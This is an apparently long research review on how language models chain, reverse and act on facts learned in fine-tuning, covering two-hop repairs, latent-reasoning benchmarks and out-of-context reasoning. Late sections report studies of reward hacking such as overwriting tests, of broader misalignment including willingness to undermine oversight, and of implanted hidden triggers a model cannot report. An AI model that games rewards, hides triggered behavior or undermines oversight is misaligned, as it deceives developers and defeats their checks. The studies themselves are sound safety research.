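To see what the second step had to work with, Shi examined the model's hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the country. Shi compared it with the original model's states at the new country's name, as in "This is about Latvia", and at the old country's name. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, the phrase was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 percent of questions before the change and only 38 percent afterwards. So in most cases, the layers that look up the language still received a state closer to the old country.

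When Shi replaced this state with the original model's state for the new country, Qwen2.5's accuracy on one form of the questions rose from between 21 and 28 percent to about 55 percent, whichever of several training methods had taught it the fact. Using the state for the old country or an unrelated one did not help. The model's knowledge of Latvia was intact and usable. Fine-tuning had taught the model to answer "Latvia" when asked about Lipnitskaya's citizenship, but had not made the description of her country work like the word "Latvia".

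Shi's repair trains for this directly. While fine-tuning on the new fact, it adds a term for the distance

‖h(phrase) − h₀(name)‖² / ‖h₀(name)‖²

where h(phrase) is the state of the model in training at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and h₀(name) is the original model's state at the word "Latvia", both from the same layer. Another term holds the same phrases about three other people where they were, so that the model doesn't make everyone a Latvian. No two-hop questions enter the training.

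With this repair, the models scored between 62 and 71 percent, higher than on facts they had learned in pretraining. When Shi changed only the target, training the phrase toward the vector that makes the model output "Latvia", the scores fell to 22 or 23 percent, below ordinary fine-tuning. Training it toward the vector that represents "Latvia" at the network's input gave 25 to 27 percent. This probably explains why the extra loss terms that Balesni and colleagues tried did so little, since they used these same two kinds of target. Shi's repair also produced Llama 3's higher score on their test with invented people and real places, and it raised Qwen2.5's score on that test to 41 percent.

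Shi's scoring was lenient, counting an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the output to either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule, the repaired models still beat ordinary fine-tuning, but scores fell to 45 to 53 percent for the repaired models and 11 to 21 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. The repair also damaged other knowledge. Of the facts a model had previously known about other subjects with the same relation, the repaired models kept between 46 and 66 percent, which is better than ordinary fine-tuning but still a large loss.

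The same weakness affects what a model learned in pretraining. Shi retrained Qwen2.5, using the extra terms, on true facts it already knew. Accuracy on two-hop questions whose second steps were not included in this training rose from 75 to 89 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57 percent.

Shi tested only factual questions. If the same account applies to values, a model can learn to say that Larkspur protects privacy without the name "Larkspur" calling up much of what the model already knows about privacy.

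### Two repairs on the same test

Shi also ran Dai and colleagues' repair, using their published settings, on the 213 questions:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions: original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Two-hop questions: ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Two-hop questions: Dai and colleagues' repair | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| Two-hop questions: Shi's repair | 71% | 62% | 63% |
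| Unrelated facts kept: ordinary fine-tuning | 83% | 65% | 75% |
| Unrelated facts kept: Dai and colleagues' repair | 55% | 7% | 47% |
| Unrelated facts kept: Shi's repair | 92% | 79% | 92% |

On these questions, Dai and colleagues' repair did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in all three models. On a broader score that Shi also reports, the repair trailed by one point in two models and led by three points in Qwen2.5. But that score includes many questions whose answer is the newly taught word itself, which ordinary fine-tuning already gets right more than 80 percent of the time, so it is a weak measure of whether a model can use a new fact as a first step.

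The results for unrelated facts are even worse. After the repair, Llama 3 could answer only 7 percent of the unrelated questions it had answered correctly before. At these settings the method had damaged the model generally, so low two-hop scores are to be expected.

These results don't refute those of Dai and colleagues, who found gains in every paired comparison. They taught 1,000 unfamiliar facts at once to models with one to three billion weights, whereas Shi changed one familiar fact at a time in larger models. The kind of fact may matter because the repair copies a subject's late state into the middle layers. For a protein the model has barely heard of, that state may contain little besides the new fact. For Lipnitskaya, it may still contain Russia, and copying it would reinforce the old answer. Neither study tested this. At a minimum, the repair's settings don't transfer between uses,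 and Shi's repair is stronger whenever the model already knows the second fact.

### When both facts are new

The explanations are compatible because they apply to different parts of the chain. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* and in Zhang and Chen's study, the network finds Hay but can't use the birthplace fact, which it has seen only as a direct question. In Shi's experiments, the model can use what it knows about Latvia, because Latvia appeared in many pretraining sentences, but the first step doesn't produce Latvia in a usable form. A model that learns both facts by fine-tuning probably has both problems, which would explain why Balesni and colleagues found some chaining when the second fact was an old one and none when both were invented.

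Several repairs let small networks trained from scratch combine two synthetic facts. Looped networks answered more than half of the questions when neither fact had appeared in a two-hop question during training, and Baton answered nearly all of them as long as training scored only the answers. Both needed training on two-hop questions about other facts. Identity statements don't require this training, but they work reliably only if the questions use very few relations, and they seem to work by linking the subject directly to the answer.

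None of these repairs reliably lets pretrained language models combine two new facts. Dai and colleagues tested the closest case, using real facts that the models did not know, and accuracy stayed below 20 percent after their repair. Their models reached 30 to 61 percent after fine-tuning on only the facts behind a single two-hop question, but a model that has just learned two answers, one of them correct, can often succeed by repeating one. With 100 or more facts in training, accuracy was 8 to 18 percent.

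Shi's repaired models correctly answered 85 to 89 percent of questions for which fine-tuning had changed both facts. This does not show that models can combine two newly trained facts, because the entities are real ones that the models already knew, and the answer is a word that the training had just taught them to produce. Ordinary fine-tuning does nearly as well on questions that end in such a word. When Shi used invented subjects, the second fact was always one the model had learned in pretraining. In one such test, which linked each invented subject to three real entities, the repair raised accuracy from 8 to 34 percent on one set of questions and from 4 to 21 percent on another. Shi's method corrects the state that the second step receives, but nothing in it would teach the upper layers a birthplace that they have never had to look up.

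## Do larger models or written reasoning remove these limits?

Looped layers, extra loss terms and identity statements are research tools, and most of them have worked well only in small networks. Developers of commercial models mostly train larger models on more text instead, and let them reason in writing before they answer. Larger models have become much better at chaining facts they learned in pretraining, and written reasoning works well for chaining new facts. Neither helps as much when a model has to reverse a new fact.

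### Chains of known facts

The strongest results without written steps come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. In a test with 24 newly written questions, the model had to give its answer at once, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of its 540 answers. One question starts from Belgrade's airport, which bears the name of an inventor. The model has to work out who he is, count the letters in his surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Other versions replace Belgrade with a description, and each row of this table adds a step to the one above it:

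| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "Einstein's birthplace" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The tester put Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at two or three. Each score comes from only 20 or 50 answers, and the tester chose these questions because they were instructive, so they show where Astra starts to fail but are a poor measure of its average performance. Astra may also have reached some answers without working through every step. On a separate benchmark of lookup chains, GPT-5.5 was right 63 percent of the time and Astra 100 percent, including on chains of ten steps.

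An earlier test is more systematic and covers more models, among them GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of its questions start from a fact that is a whole number, such as a person's age at death or the number of seats a state has in the House of Representatives. The model then uses that number to find an item in a list, such as the element with that atomic number, the state in that position in the order of joining the United States, or the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus that number. One question asks which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, so the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Longer questions add further steps, such as going from a state to its motto.

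The design makes memorized answers unlikely. Hardly any text mentions Tesla and radon together, so a model has had little chance to learn the link as a single fact. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score less than 5 percent. The test also leaves out descriptions that a model can read as a name. "17th US president" is so commonly used for Andrew Johnson that asking for the 17th president's birthday takes little more than one step. An answer counted only if the model gave it immediately.

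| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

A count from 1 to 300, placed after the question in the prompt, raised the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two hops and 18 percent on three, and Opus 4 scored 17 and 5 percent. The count gives the network 300 more positions at which to compute, and the state that produces the answer can draw on all of them through attention. It adds no layers and no information about the question. Repeating the question several times instead worked about as well.

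Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. To work around this, the tester supplied the beginning of the model's reply and counted the answer as wrong if any reasoning came back. The tester estimated a little under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

These numbers are a large improvement on GPT-4o's 7.6 percent on SOCRATES, the 2024 test that filtered out shortcuts. GPT-4o did worst there when the bridge entity was a year, and most bridges in the newer test are also numbers. But much of the old failure remains. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single questions correctly and, with written reasoning, 96.8 percent of the chained ones. Without written reasoning it did worse than Opus 4, which puts it below 31 percent on two-hop questions, so it failed to combine more than two thirds of the pairs of facts it knew.

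The drop at four hops is also steeper than one would expect if models simply made more mistakes on longer chains. If Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at each join 60 percent of the time, it would score

0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent on three hops, and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22 percent on four.

Its three-hop score of 34 percent is close to this, but it scored near chance on four-hop questions, possibly because the network runs out of layers. The four-hop questions may also be harder in other ways.

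### A two-hop question that smaller models fail

Much smaller models do badly on a question that looks far easier. Allen-Zhu tested this in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, published in November 2026, using 64 models pretrained from scratch in 2025. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion weights and were trained on one or two trillion tokens of high-quality web text. Some were transformers, and the others replaced attention with a running memory that needs less computation.

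The prompt contained seven short sentences, about 100 tokens. Three gave people's birth years, and three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The last asked for the birth year of one of the second three people. For example, if Marta was born in 1962 and Tom was born in the same year as Marta, the model had to give 1962 as Tom's birth year. The prompt contained all the facts the model needed. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 percent.

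After one trillion tokens, every model except the transformers with eight billion weights scored within five points of that. The exceptions scored about 50 percent. If a model follows the link for a share q of the questions and guesses on the rest, then

q + (1 − q)/3 = 0.5, so q = 0.25.

The best models seem to have followed the link about a quarter of the time. That advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. When the prompt stated a year directly and contained no unrelated text, the models found it at least 99.1 percent of the time. Asking about cities or colleges instead of birth years didn't change the result.

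Larger models handle such chains well. When the prompt listed all the facts in tables and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75 percent of four-hop questions right. The two results are compatible because the models differ in several ways. Allen-Zhu's models were only pretrained, whereas Opus 4.5 has had further training, much of it on reasoning. Allen-Zhu's models are also small. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, has about 50 times as many weights as the largest of them and was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. The partial success of the eight-billion-weight transformers suggests that the skill was just beginning to appear at that size.

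Training text also matters. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, transformers with fewer than 100 million weights quickly became almost perfect at a multi-hop retrieval task when their training data contained examples of it. Web text evidently contains few such examples, or has them in a form that small models can't learn from. Allen-Zhu argues that a skill missing at the end of pretraining is hard to add later, and recommends mixing reasoning examples into pretraining early. Outsiders can't tell whether the leading developers already do this, so they can't tell how much of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra came from size and how much from better-chosen text.

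### Why larger models improve, and on which facts

One general measure does track the improvement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it comes from the training loss:

perplexity = exp(loss / number of tokens)

A perplexity of 8 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Larger models trained on more text reach lower perplexity. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps, and that some architecture changes also help. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without written steps. A plausible explanation is that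 once a model predicts the easy words well, more of its remaining loss comes from words it can predict only by combining facts.

GPT-6 Astra may also have benefited from its architecture. According to press reports that draganover cites, it is a looped transformer, so a second pass through the same layers could look up a fact that the network has stored only once. The tester who wrote the 24 questions suspects that this helps Astra, but comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol can't settle the question because the two models differ in other ways too.

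All of this evidence concerns natural facts. The tests of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra did not involve training on new facts, so they don't show whether either model could chain two facts it had just learned by fine-tuning. The results on this question are older and less encouraging. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, GPT-4o stayed at chance on invented couples, as did models with seven or eight billion weights. In the 2023 tests on GPT-3, reverse accuracy didn't rise with model size either.

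Scale may help less with new facts than with familiar ones. Radon, for example, appears in many training texts and in many roles, and a large network has room to store facts about it in more than one layer. When a fact appears only in a few hundred fine-tuning examples, all of them direct statements, the training does not push even a large network to store it in the layers where a second step needs it.

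### Writing the bridge down

Written reasoning avoids this problem for two-hop questions. Once a model has written "Russ's spouse is Hay", it can recall the second fact in the forward direction by completing "Hay was born in", so it doesn't need a second copy of the birthplace in its upper layers. Written steps worked for the invented couples on which all four models had failed without them.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, 2026) tested how much written reasoning helps with newly trained facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that could already reason in writing, on documents about two invented systems of categories with nonsense names. If the categories were real, the documents might state that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, and the test would ask what is true of dogs.

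The researchers then trained the model to search its own memory. They first fine-tuned it on a few examples of good reasoning, written by another model that had the correct answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and training strengthened whatever led to correct answers. Both steps used questions about only the first system, so the model's only training on the second system came from the documents.

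On conclusions that require chaining, such as the one about dogs, the reasoning model did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It did comparably well on the second system, so it had learned a way of using stored facts that carried over to facts it had never practiced on. Lampinen's earlier method, which adds a model's written inferences to the training data, did not improve results on the second system because it helps only with facts whose inferences have been written out.

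### Searching for a name

Unlike two-hop questions, reversal questions have no intermediate fact for the model to write down. A model asked who directed "A Journey Through Time" can restate the question, but it still has to produce the name Daphne Barrington from the title. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li found that writing out steps did not help their models answer this kind of question.

A model can succeed if it happens to think of Barrington for another reason, because it can then recall what she directed (the forward direction) and compare that with the question. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this on the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. In one successful case, the question described a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a crime novelist and more than a dozen other people,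 some of them twice, and rejected each because the description didn't fit.

For this to work, the model must propose the right name and then check it correctly:

P(success) = P(right name proposed) × P(check is right, given that name)

To help with the first factor, the researchers had to train the model to produce random names from the set of 120 on request, in addition to training it on the facts. Without this, the model might never have produced a name that had appeared only at the start of training sentences. The second factor was also a problem because the model was often unreliable when checking its own recollections.

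The reasoning model's accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt, though it rose with more attempts. The same model fine-tuned on the facts without written reasoning failed even with 16 attempts. On the invented categories, the reasoning model also did much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt on reversals that no other fact could help with. It did much better when it could reach the answer by chaining through another fact.

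The celebrity test also made the search easier than usual, since only 120 names were possible. If a model proposed them in random order without repeating any, it would need about 60 checks on average to reach the right one. With thousands of names, this method would be impractical unless the description ruled out most of them.

Written reasoning often removes these limits for real people and things. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model could go through famous actors and recall each one's mother, and Tom Cruise would come up early. This may partly explain why written reasoning nearly closed the gap for GPT-5 on Wikipedia facts. But its score on direct questions also rose, so much of the gain probably came from better recall in general. Chaudhry and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which models also recalled single facts better after writing about related topics. Many of these facts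 may also have appeared on the web in both orders. A fact that a model has seen only in a few fine-tuning documents has neither advantage, unless its description happens to point to a small group of names the model already tends to produce.

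## Do the same failures appear when the trained text describes behavior?

An instruction, like a fact, has two parts that can come in either order. "When you hear the alarm, leave the building" and "Leave the building when you hear the alarm" mean the same thing. In the third experiment of *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested whether the order affects how well a language model follows instructions from its training data. They wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". They trained some Llama-1 models on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" and others on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also contained the question followed by its answer, so the models could learn that the instructions predict what follows a question. The researchers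 tested the models on the other 100 questions.

Models of all three sizes, from 7 to 30 billion parameters, gave the instructed answer more than 80 percent of the time when the instructions had put the question before the answer, but less than 7 percent of the time when the order was reversed. Even that small score probably doesn't reflect learning, because a model can sometimes succeed by picking an answer it has seen that suits the question.

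This is the reversal curse again, because following an answer-first instruction means going from its second half to its first. People often describe behavior in this order. "Larkspur leaves out medical details when it writes to clients" puts the behavior before the situation, but in the office the model encounters the situation first. The 80 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test repeated each question word for word and a model could complete a memorized string without treating the sentence as an instruction.

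### Recalling a description and acting on it

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "Pangolin answers in German". They then tested the models on 100 questions per chatbot, using prompts that named the chatbot but not its task. They call this the one-hop version because the name leads directly to the description. A model that replies in German as Pangolin can't be completing a memorized string, because its reply has no words in common with the description.

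They first trained the largest GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description. It scored at most 6 percent, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. The reversal curse can't explain this failure, because the descriptions put the name before the task, as the test did.

The researchers then replaced the copies with 300 ChatGPT-written paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the score rose to 17 percent. They also described three further chatbots and added examples of their replies, so that the models could learn that a description predicts behavior. These examples had no effect without paraphrases, but with them the largest GPT-3 reached 37 percent and the smallest 10 percent. Berglund and colleagues don't know why paraphrases help so much, though they point out that the same fact appears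 in many wordings in real pretraining text.

Given enough training text, even the smallest models could state a chatbot's task when a new prompt asked for it. They improved much less at doing the task. The average also hides large differences between tasks. With both paraphrases and examples, the results were as follows:

| Chatbot and task | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Llama-1, 13 billion weights |
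|---|---|---|
| Quokka: always reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 98% |
| Raccoon: give the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 31% |
| Aardvark: give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal: name the sentiment of the input | 10% | 35% |
| Kakapo: pick out the name in the input | 10% | 0% |
| Pangolin: answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross: answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

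Quokka's description contains the required reply word for word, so that task tests recall, and it alone supplies about 14 of GPT-3's 37 points. Pangolin and Albatross, by contrast, have to respond in ways that pretraining discourages, since an English question rarely precedes a German answer or a deliberately wrong one. That may be why they failed, and it is a discouraging sign for an assistant like Larkspur, which has to hold back a detail that would make its answer more complete.

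The two-hop version removed the chatbot's name from the prompt. Some training documents stated that an invented company, Latent, had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt then asked how Latent's AI assistant would reply. The best model, Llama-1 13B, scored 9 percent, and apart from the German task the scores were close to zero. With one prompt format, though, GPT-3 models answered in German on most test questions. No keyword connected that prompt to the sentence about German, so the models must have joined the two facts. Scores on the same task had been zero in the one-hop version with another format, which shows how much these results depend on wording. Across seven formats for the one-hop test, the largest GPT-3 scored from 5 to 42 percent.

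All of these models are old, and Evans notes that the 2023 papers on out-of-context reasoning studied models that are weak by current standards. Larger models acted on descriptions from training more often, but they also did better when the description was in the prompt. Between the two largest GPT-3 models, the score with the description in the prompt grew faster than the score from training, so size alone did not close the gap.

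### Descriptions that conflict with examples

Nothing in the chatbot data contradicted the descriptions, but a deployed model has usually trained on a great many examples that point some other way. For *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans built this conflict deliberately. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on 24 example exchanges in which the assistant refused to advise on body parts and gave advice on broken objects. They also trained it on statements about other body parts and objects, some of which recommended the opposite, for instance that chatbots should always answer questions about toes. Each statement appeared in 200 wordings. They then measured how far the statements moved the model, compared with a model that had trained on the examples alone:

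shift = s × (log [p(advice) / p(refusal)] with statements − log [p(advice) / p(refusal)] without)

The variable s is 1 if the statements recommended advice and −1 if they recommended refusal, so a positive shift means the model moved in the recommended direction. The average shift over 20 runs was 0.58. Since e^0.58 is about 1.8, the odds of the recommended reply nearly doubled, which would raise a 1 percent chance of advice to about 1.8 percent. Meinke and Evans give 3 percent instead of 1.8, but with either figure the model would still refuse almost every time.

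The second task let them compare models of different sizes. The examples were teacher profiles in which 80 percent of teachers in European countries were men and 80 percent of those in African countries were women, or the reverse. Statements about a country missing from the examples, such as Italy, said the opposite, that nearly all its teachers were women. A model that followed the examples would write about a woman 20 percent of the time, and one that followed the statements would do so about 90 percent of the time. The statements shifted the largest GPT-3 by 0.52 in log-odds, enough to move 20 percent to about 30. They shifted Llama-2 7B by 1.46, enough to reach about 52 percent, so they influenced that model roughly as much as the examples did. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 0.4 billion weights, shifted by 0.31.

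In a two-hop variation, the statements still named the country but the prompt named its capital, so the model had to get from Rome to Italy and from Italy to the statement about teachers. The shift fell from 0.52 to 0.31 in the largest GPT-3 and from 1.46 to 0.35 in Llama-2 7B. The first step relied on a fact from pretraining and the second on a new one, the combination that small networks trained from scratch performed worst on. Some effect remained, even though the prompt didn't refer to the statement.

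### From behavior back to the name

A model in use sometimes has to go the other way, working out which description applies from a situation that possibly includes its own earlier replies. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. They kept Pangolin, limited Albatross to wrong answers of "yes" or "no", and invented Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. Then they put sample replies from one chatbot into the conversation as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves.

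After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when it saw no sample replies. It did not recognize the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini recognized none of the three. The models were better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot, so they often noticed the pattern in the replies but did not connect it to the name.

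Imran and colleagues suggest two mechanisms for Pangolin. The network might first identify the replies as German and then retrieve which chatbot answers in German, which is a latent two-hop inference. Or training might have made the internal representations of the name and the description so similar that whatever activates one also activates the other. They did not test which mechanism is responsible, but a question such as which chatbot would not have written these replies could separate the two, since similarity alone would not be enough to answer it.

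### Descriptions that take effect in later training

A description that hardly changes behavior by itself can change what a model learns next. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 7B on their chatbot descriptions and then used reinforcement learning to train it on film reviews in Pangolin's name, with the reward

R = sentiment + 10 × (1 if the reply is in German, 0 otherwise)

where sentiment measures how positive the reply is, from 0 to 1. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 steps, models that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88 percent of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. Models that had trained on everything except those descriptions never found the bonus and leveled off at about 0.95. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces, and the descriptions presumably made a German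 reply just likely enough to occur.

Imran and colleagues found something similar without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. A model first trained on the chatbot descriptions reached 50 percent after four rounds, while one without that training needed all seven. GPT-4o mini did not benefit from the descriptions. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl most often after the second round. By the sixth, it did so less often than before the rounds began, even though it was behaving more like Axolotl.

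The behavior in Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, is one that developers do worry about. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the task, for example by overwriting the test that checks a program. The team, mostly at Anthropic, generated two large sets of documents about Claude. In one set, Claude always hacks its reward when it has the chance, and in the other it never does. The documents discuss the behavior without showing an example of it. After training on one set or the other, pretrained models worked on tasks that tempted them to cheat. The following are results for the largest model in an internal series and for a Haiku model:

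| | Before the documents | After "Claude always hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The descriptions moved behavior only a little in the described direction. Models trained on the "always" documents reward hacked in fewer than 10 percent of responses. A few models in the series didn't fit the pattern. The models wrote out their reasoning before acting, so some of the effect may come from a model recalling a sentence about Claude, writing it down and then following it. Hu and colleagues also made the models answer directly on a test of whether they tailor political answers to the user. The documents still had some effect with some versions of later training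 and none with others.

Documents about a Claude that never hacks made the largest model reason about its reward more than four times as often as before (last column of the table). Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to documents arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, since these still discuss maximizing reward. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) later reported a stronger version of the problem, in which models trained on claims labeled as fictional learn the claims as if they were true, and training on conversations flagged as malicious can lead models to adopt the behavior in them. They found this in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. A model can learn the label along with the claim, but it tends to lose the label with further training.

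Realistic further training removed most of the effects of Hu and colleagues' documents. The increases in deception and in overwriting tests almost disappeared, and the remaining differences in reward hacking were small. But the documents also had a delayed effect. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning, some models reasoned very little about reward. When the researchers then trained these models in a setting that rewarded hacking, all of them learned to hack, but those that had earlier trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they used an unrealistic amount of text, between 92 and 150 million tokens on a single theme. However, researchers who implant behaviors through documents now often work on that scale. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviors for testing auditors, used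 40,000 documents for each behavior.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to use such a delayed effect. Earlier work had found that a model that learns to hack its reward can become misaligned more broadly, for instance willing to undermine oversight, and that a system prompt calling hacking acceptable during training prevents the broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny wanted to get the same protection by training on documents beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. In conversation, the model seemed to have adopted this view. It spoke well of reward hacking, held to that view when challenged, and rated its own hacks more favorably.

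They then trained it on coding problems with faulty tests, which a program can pass only by cheating. Runs that had trained on the documents ended up more misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. Models given the system prompt instead of the documents stayed about as well aligned as models that never learned to hack. Documents could still steer the outcome when they linked reward hacking to something new, such as particular ethical stances. Models trained on those documents also adopted the stances when they learned to hack.

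Jose and Stastny conclude that documents are good at adding a new association and bad at overriding one the model already has, in this case the link between cheating and being a bad actor. The chatbot results fit this. GPT-3 had no settled way to reply as Aardvark, so giving calling codes was a new association, while answering in German or incorrectly went against a strong habit. But the comparison is loose, because those tests measured behavior directly and not the effect of later training. Jose and Stastny's result also means that a model's agreement with a description, which is the easiest thing for a developer to check, is weak evidence of how the model will generalize once training on real tasks begins.

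### One direction for every prompt

Hu and colleagues' documents also changed behavior in tasks that the documents did not discuss, such as political questions. Training could cause this by making a very simple change to the network that affects its responses to every prompt. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found such changes in Gemma 3 12B. They trained the model on examples instead of descriptions, so their results are only indirect evidence about described behavior. One task trained it to make cautious financial choices, the counterpart of the experiment with risky choices that Evans cites.

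They fine-tuned the model with an adapter, a small extra matrix that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed, in a single layer. Then they recorded what the adapter added to the hidden states, both on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay along nearly the same line. So they dropped the adapter and added one fixed vector v to the state:

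h′ = h + v

This was enough to produce the same generalization in most of the tasks. The words closest to the vector behind the cautious model included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Kannada. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already has a representation of caution that many of its abilities draw on, and that fine-tuning pushes the model toward it.

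If a description worked in this way, its condition could be lost, because the vector v is the same for every prompt. "Pangolin answers in German" could then push any chatbot toward German. There are small signs of this. After the reinforcement learning with the German bonus, the models also answered in German more often as two other chatbots, whose descriptions assigned them French and Spanish, though the increase was at least ten times smaller than for Pangolin. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) describes a larger slip from one subject to another, in which assistants take on traits from human characters in their training stories if the characters resemble them. For example, an assistant can pick up the habit of talking about crows in response to a trigger from helpful and friendly people in the stories.

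A fixed vector doesn't always erase the condition. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to choose the risky option only when a certain trigger was in the prompt. They added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still chose correctly nearly every time on new examples of the kind it had trained on. They attribute this to the vector changing what the last token attends to, so that the model becomes risky only when there is a trigger to attend to. When they restored the original attention queries at that token, the trigger lost its effect. However, the model could not report that it had a trigger. It had learned a conditional behavior but not a description of it, the reverse of a chatbot that can recite its task without doing it.

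### Links without a cause

Behavior can also spread from one trait to another. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five open models on facts about invented people. Everyone in a group lived in the same city, and for a fifth of the group the training data also gave the language they spoke. The test was whether the model would infer the language of the others. The researchers repeated it with pairs that have nothing to do with each other, such as a profession and a color, and with cities matched to the wrong languages. They ranked the correct answer among ten candidates, where 0 means that the model put it first and a random order would average 4.5:

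| | City and its language | City and a wrong language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The true pairs were easiest, probably because the models already knew which languages people speak where. But the models also learned the arbitrary pairs, except for Qwen's wrong languages, well enough to apply them to people they had no such information about. As few as four people per group with both traits were enough.

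The explanation that Huang and colleagues offer is the preference for a small nuclear norm, which also accounts for the identity bridge. Suppose the training data contains the facts that Ann lives in Paris, that Ann writes code in Java and that Raul lives in Paris. In a simplified version of their one-layer model, the weights that connect the two people to the two answers are

| | Ann | Raul |
|---|---|---|
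| **Paris** | 1 | 1 |
| **Java** | 1 | x |

The three facts fix three of the entries, and training determines the fourth, x, which links Raul to Java. As with the identity bridge, the nuclear norm is smaller when x is 1 than when it is 0, because one pattern, "lives in Paris and codes in Java", then covers all four entries. The calculation is the same whether or not living in Paris has anything to do with Java. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a model whose last step was a single matrix, instead of the product of two, did not learn to make such inferences. Training that kind of model tends to keep the sum of the squared entries small, and that sum, 3 + x², is smallest when x is 0.

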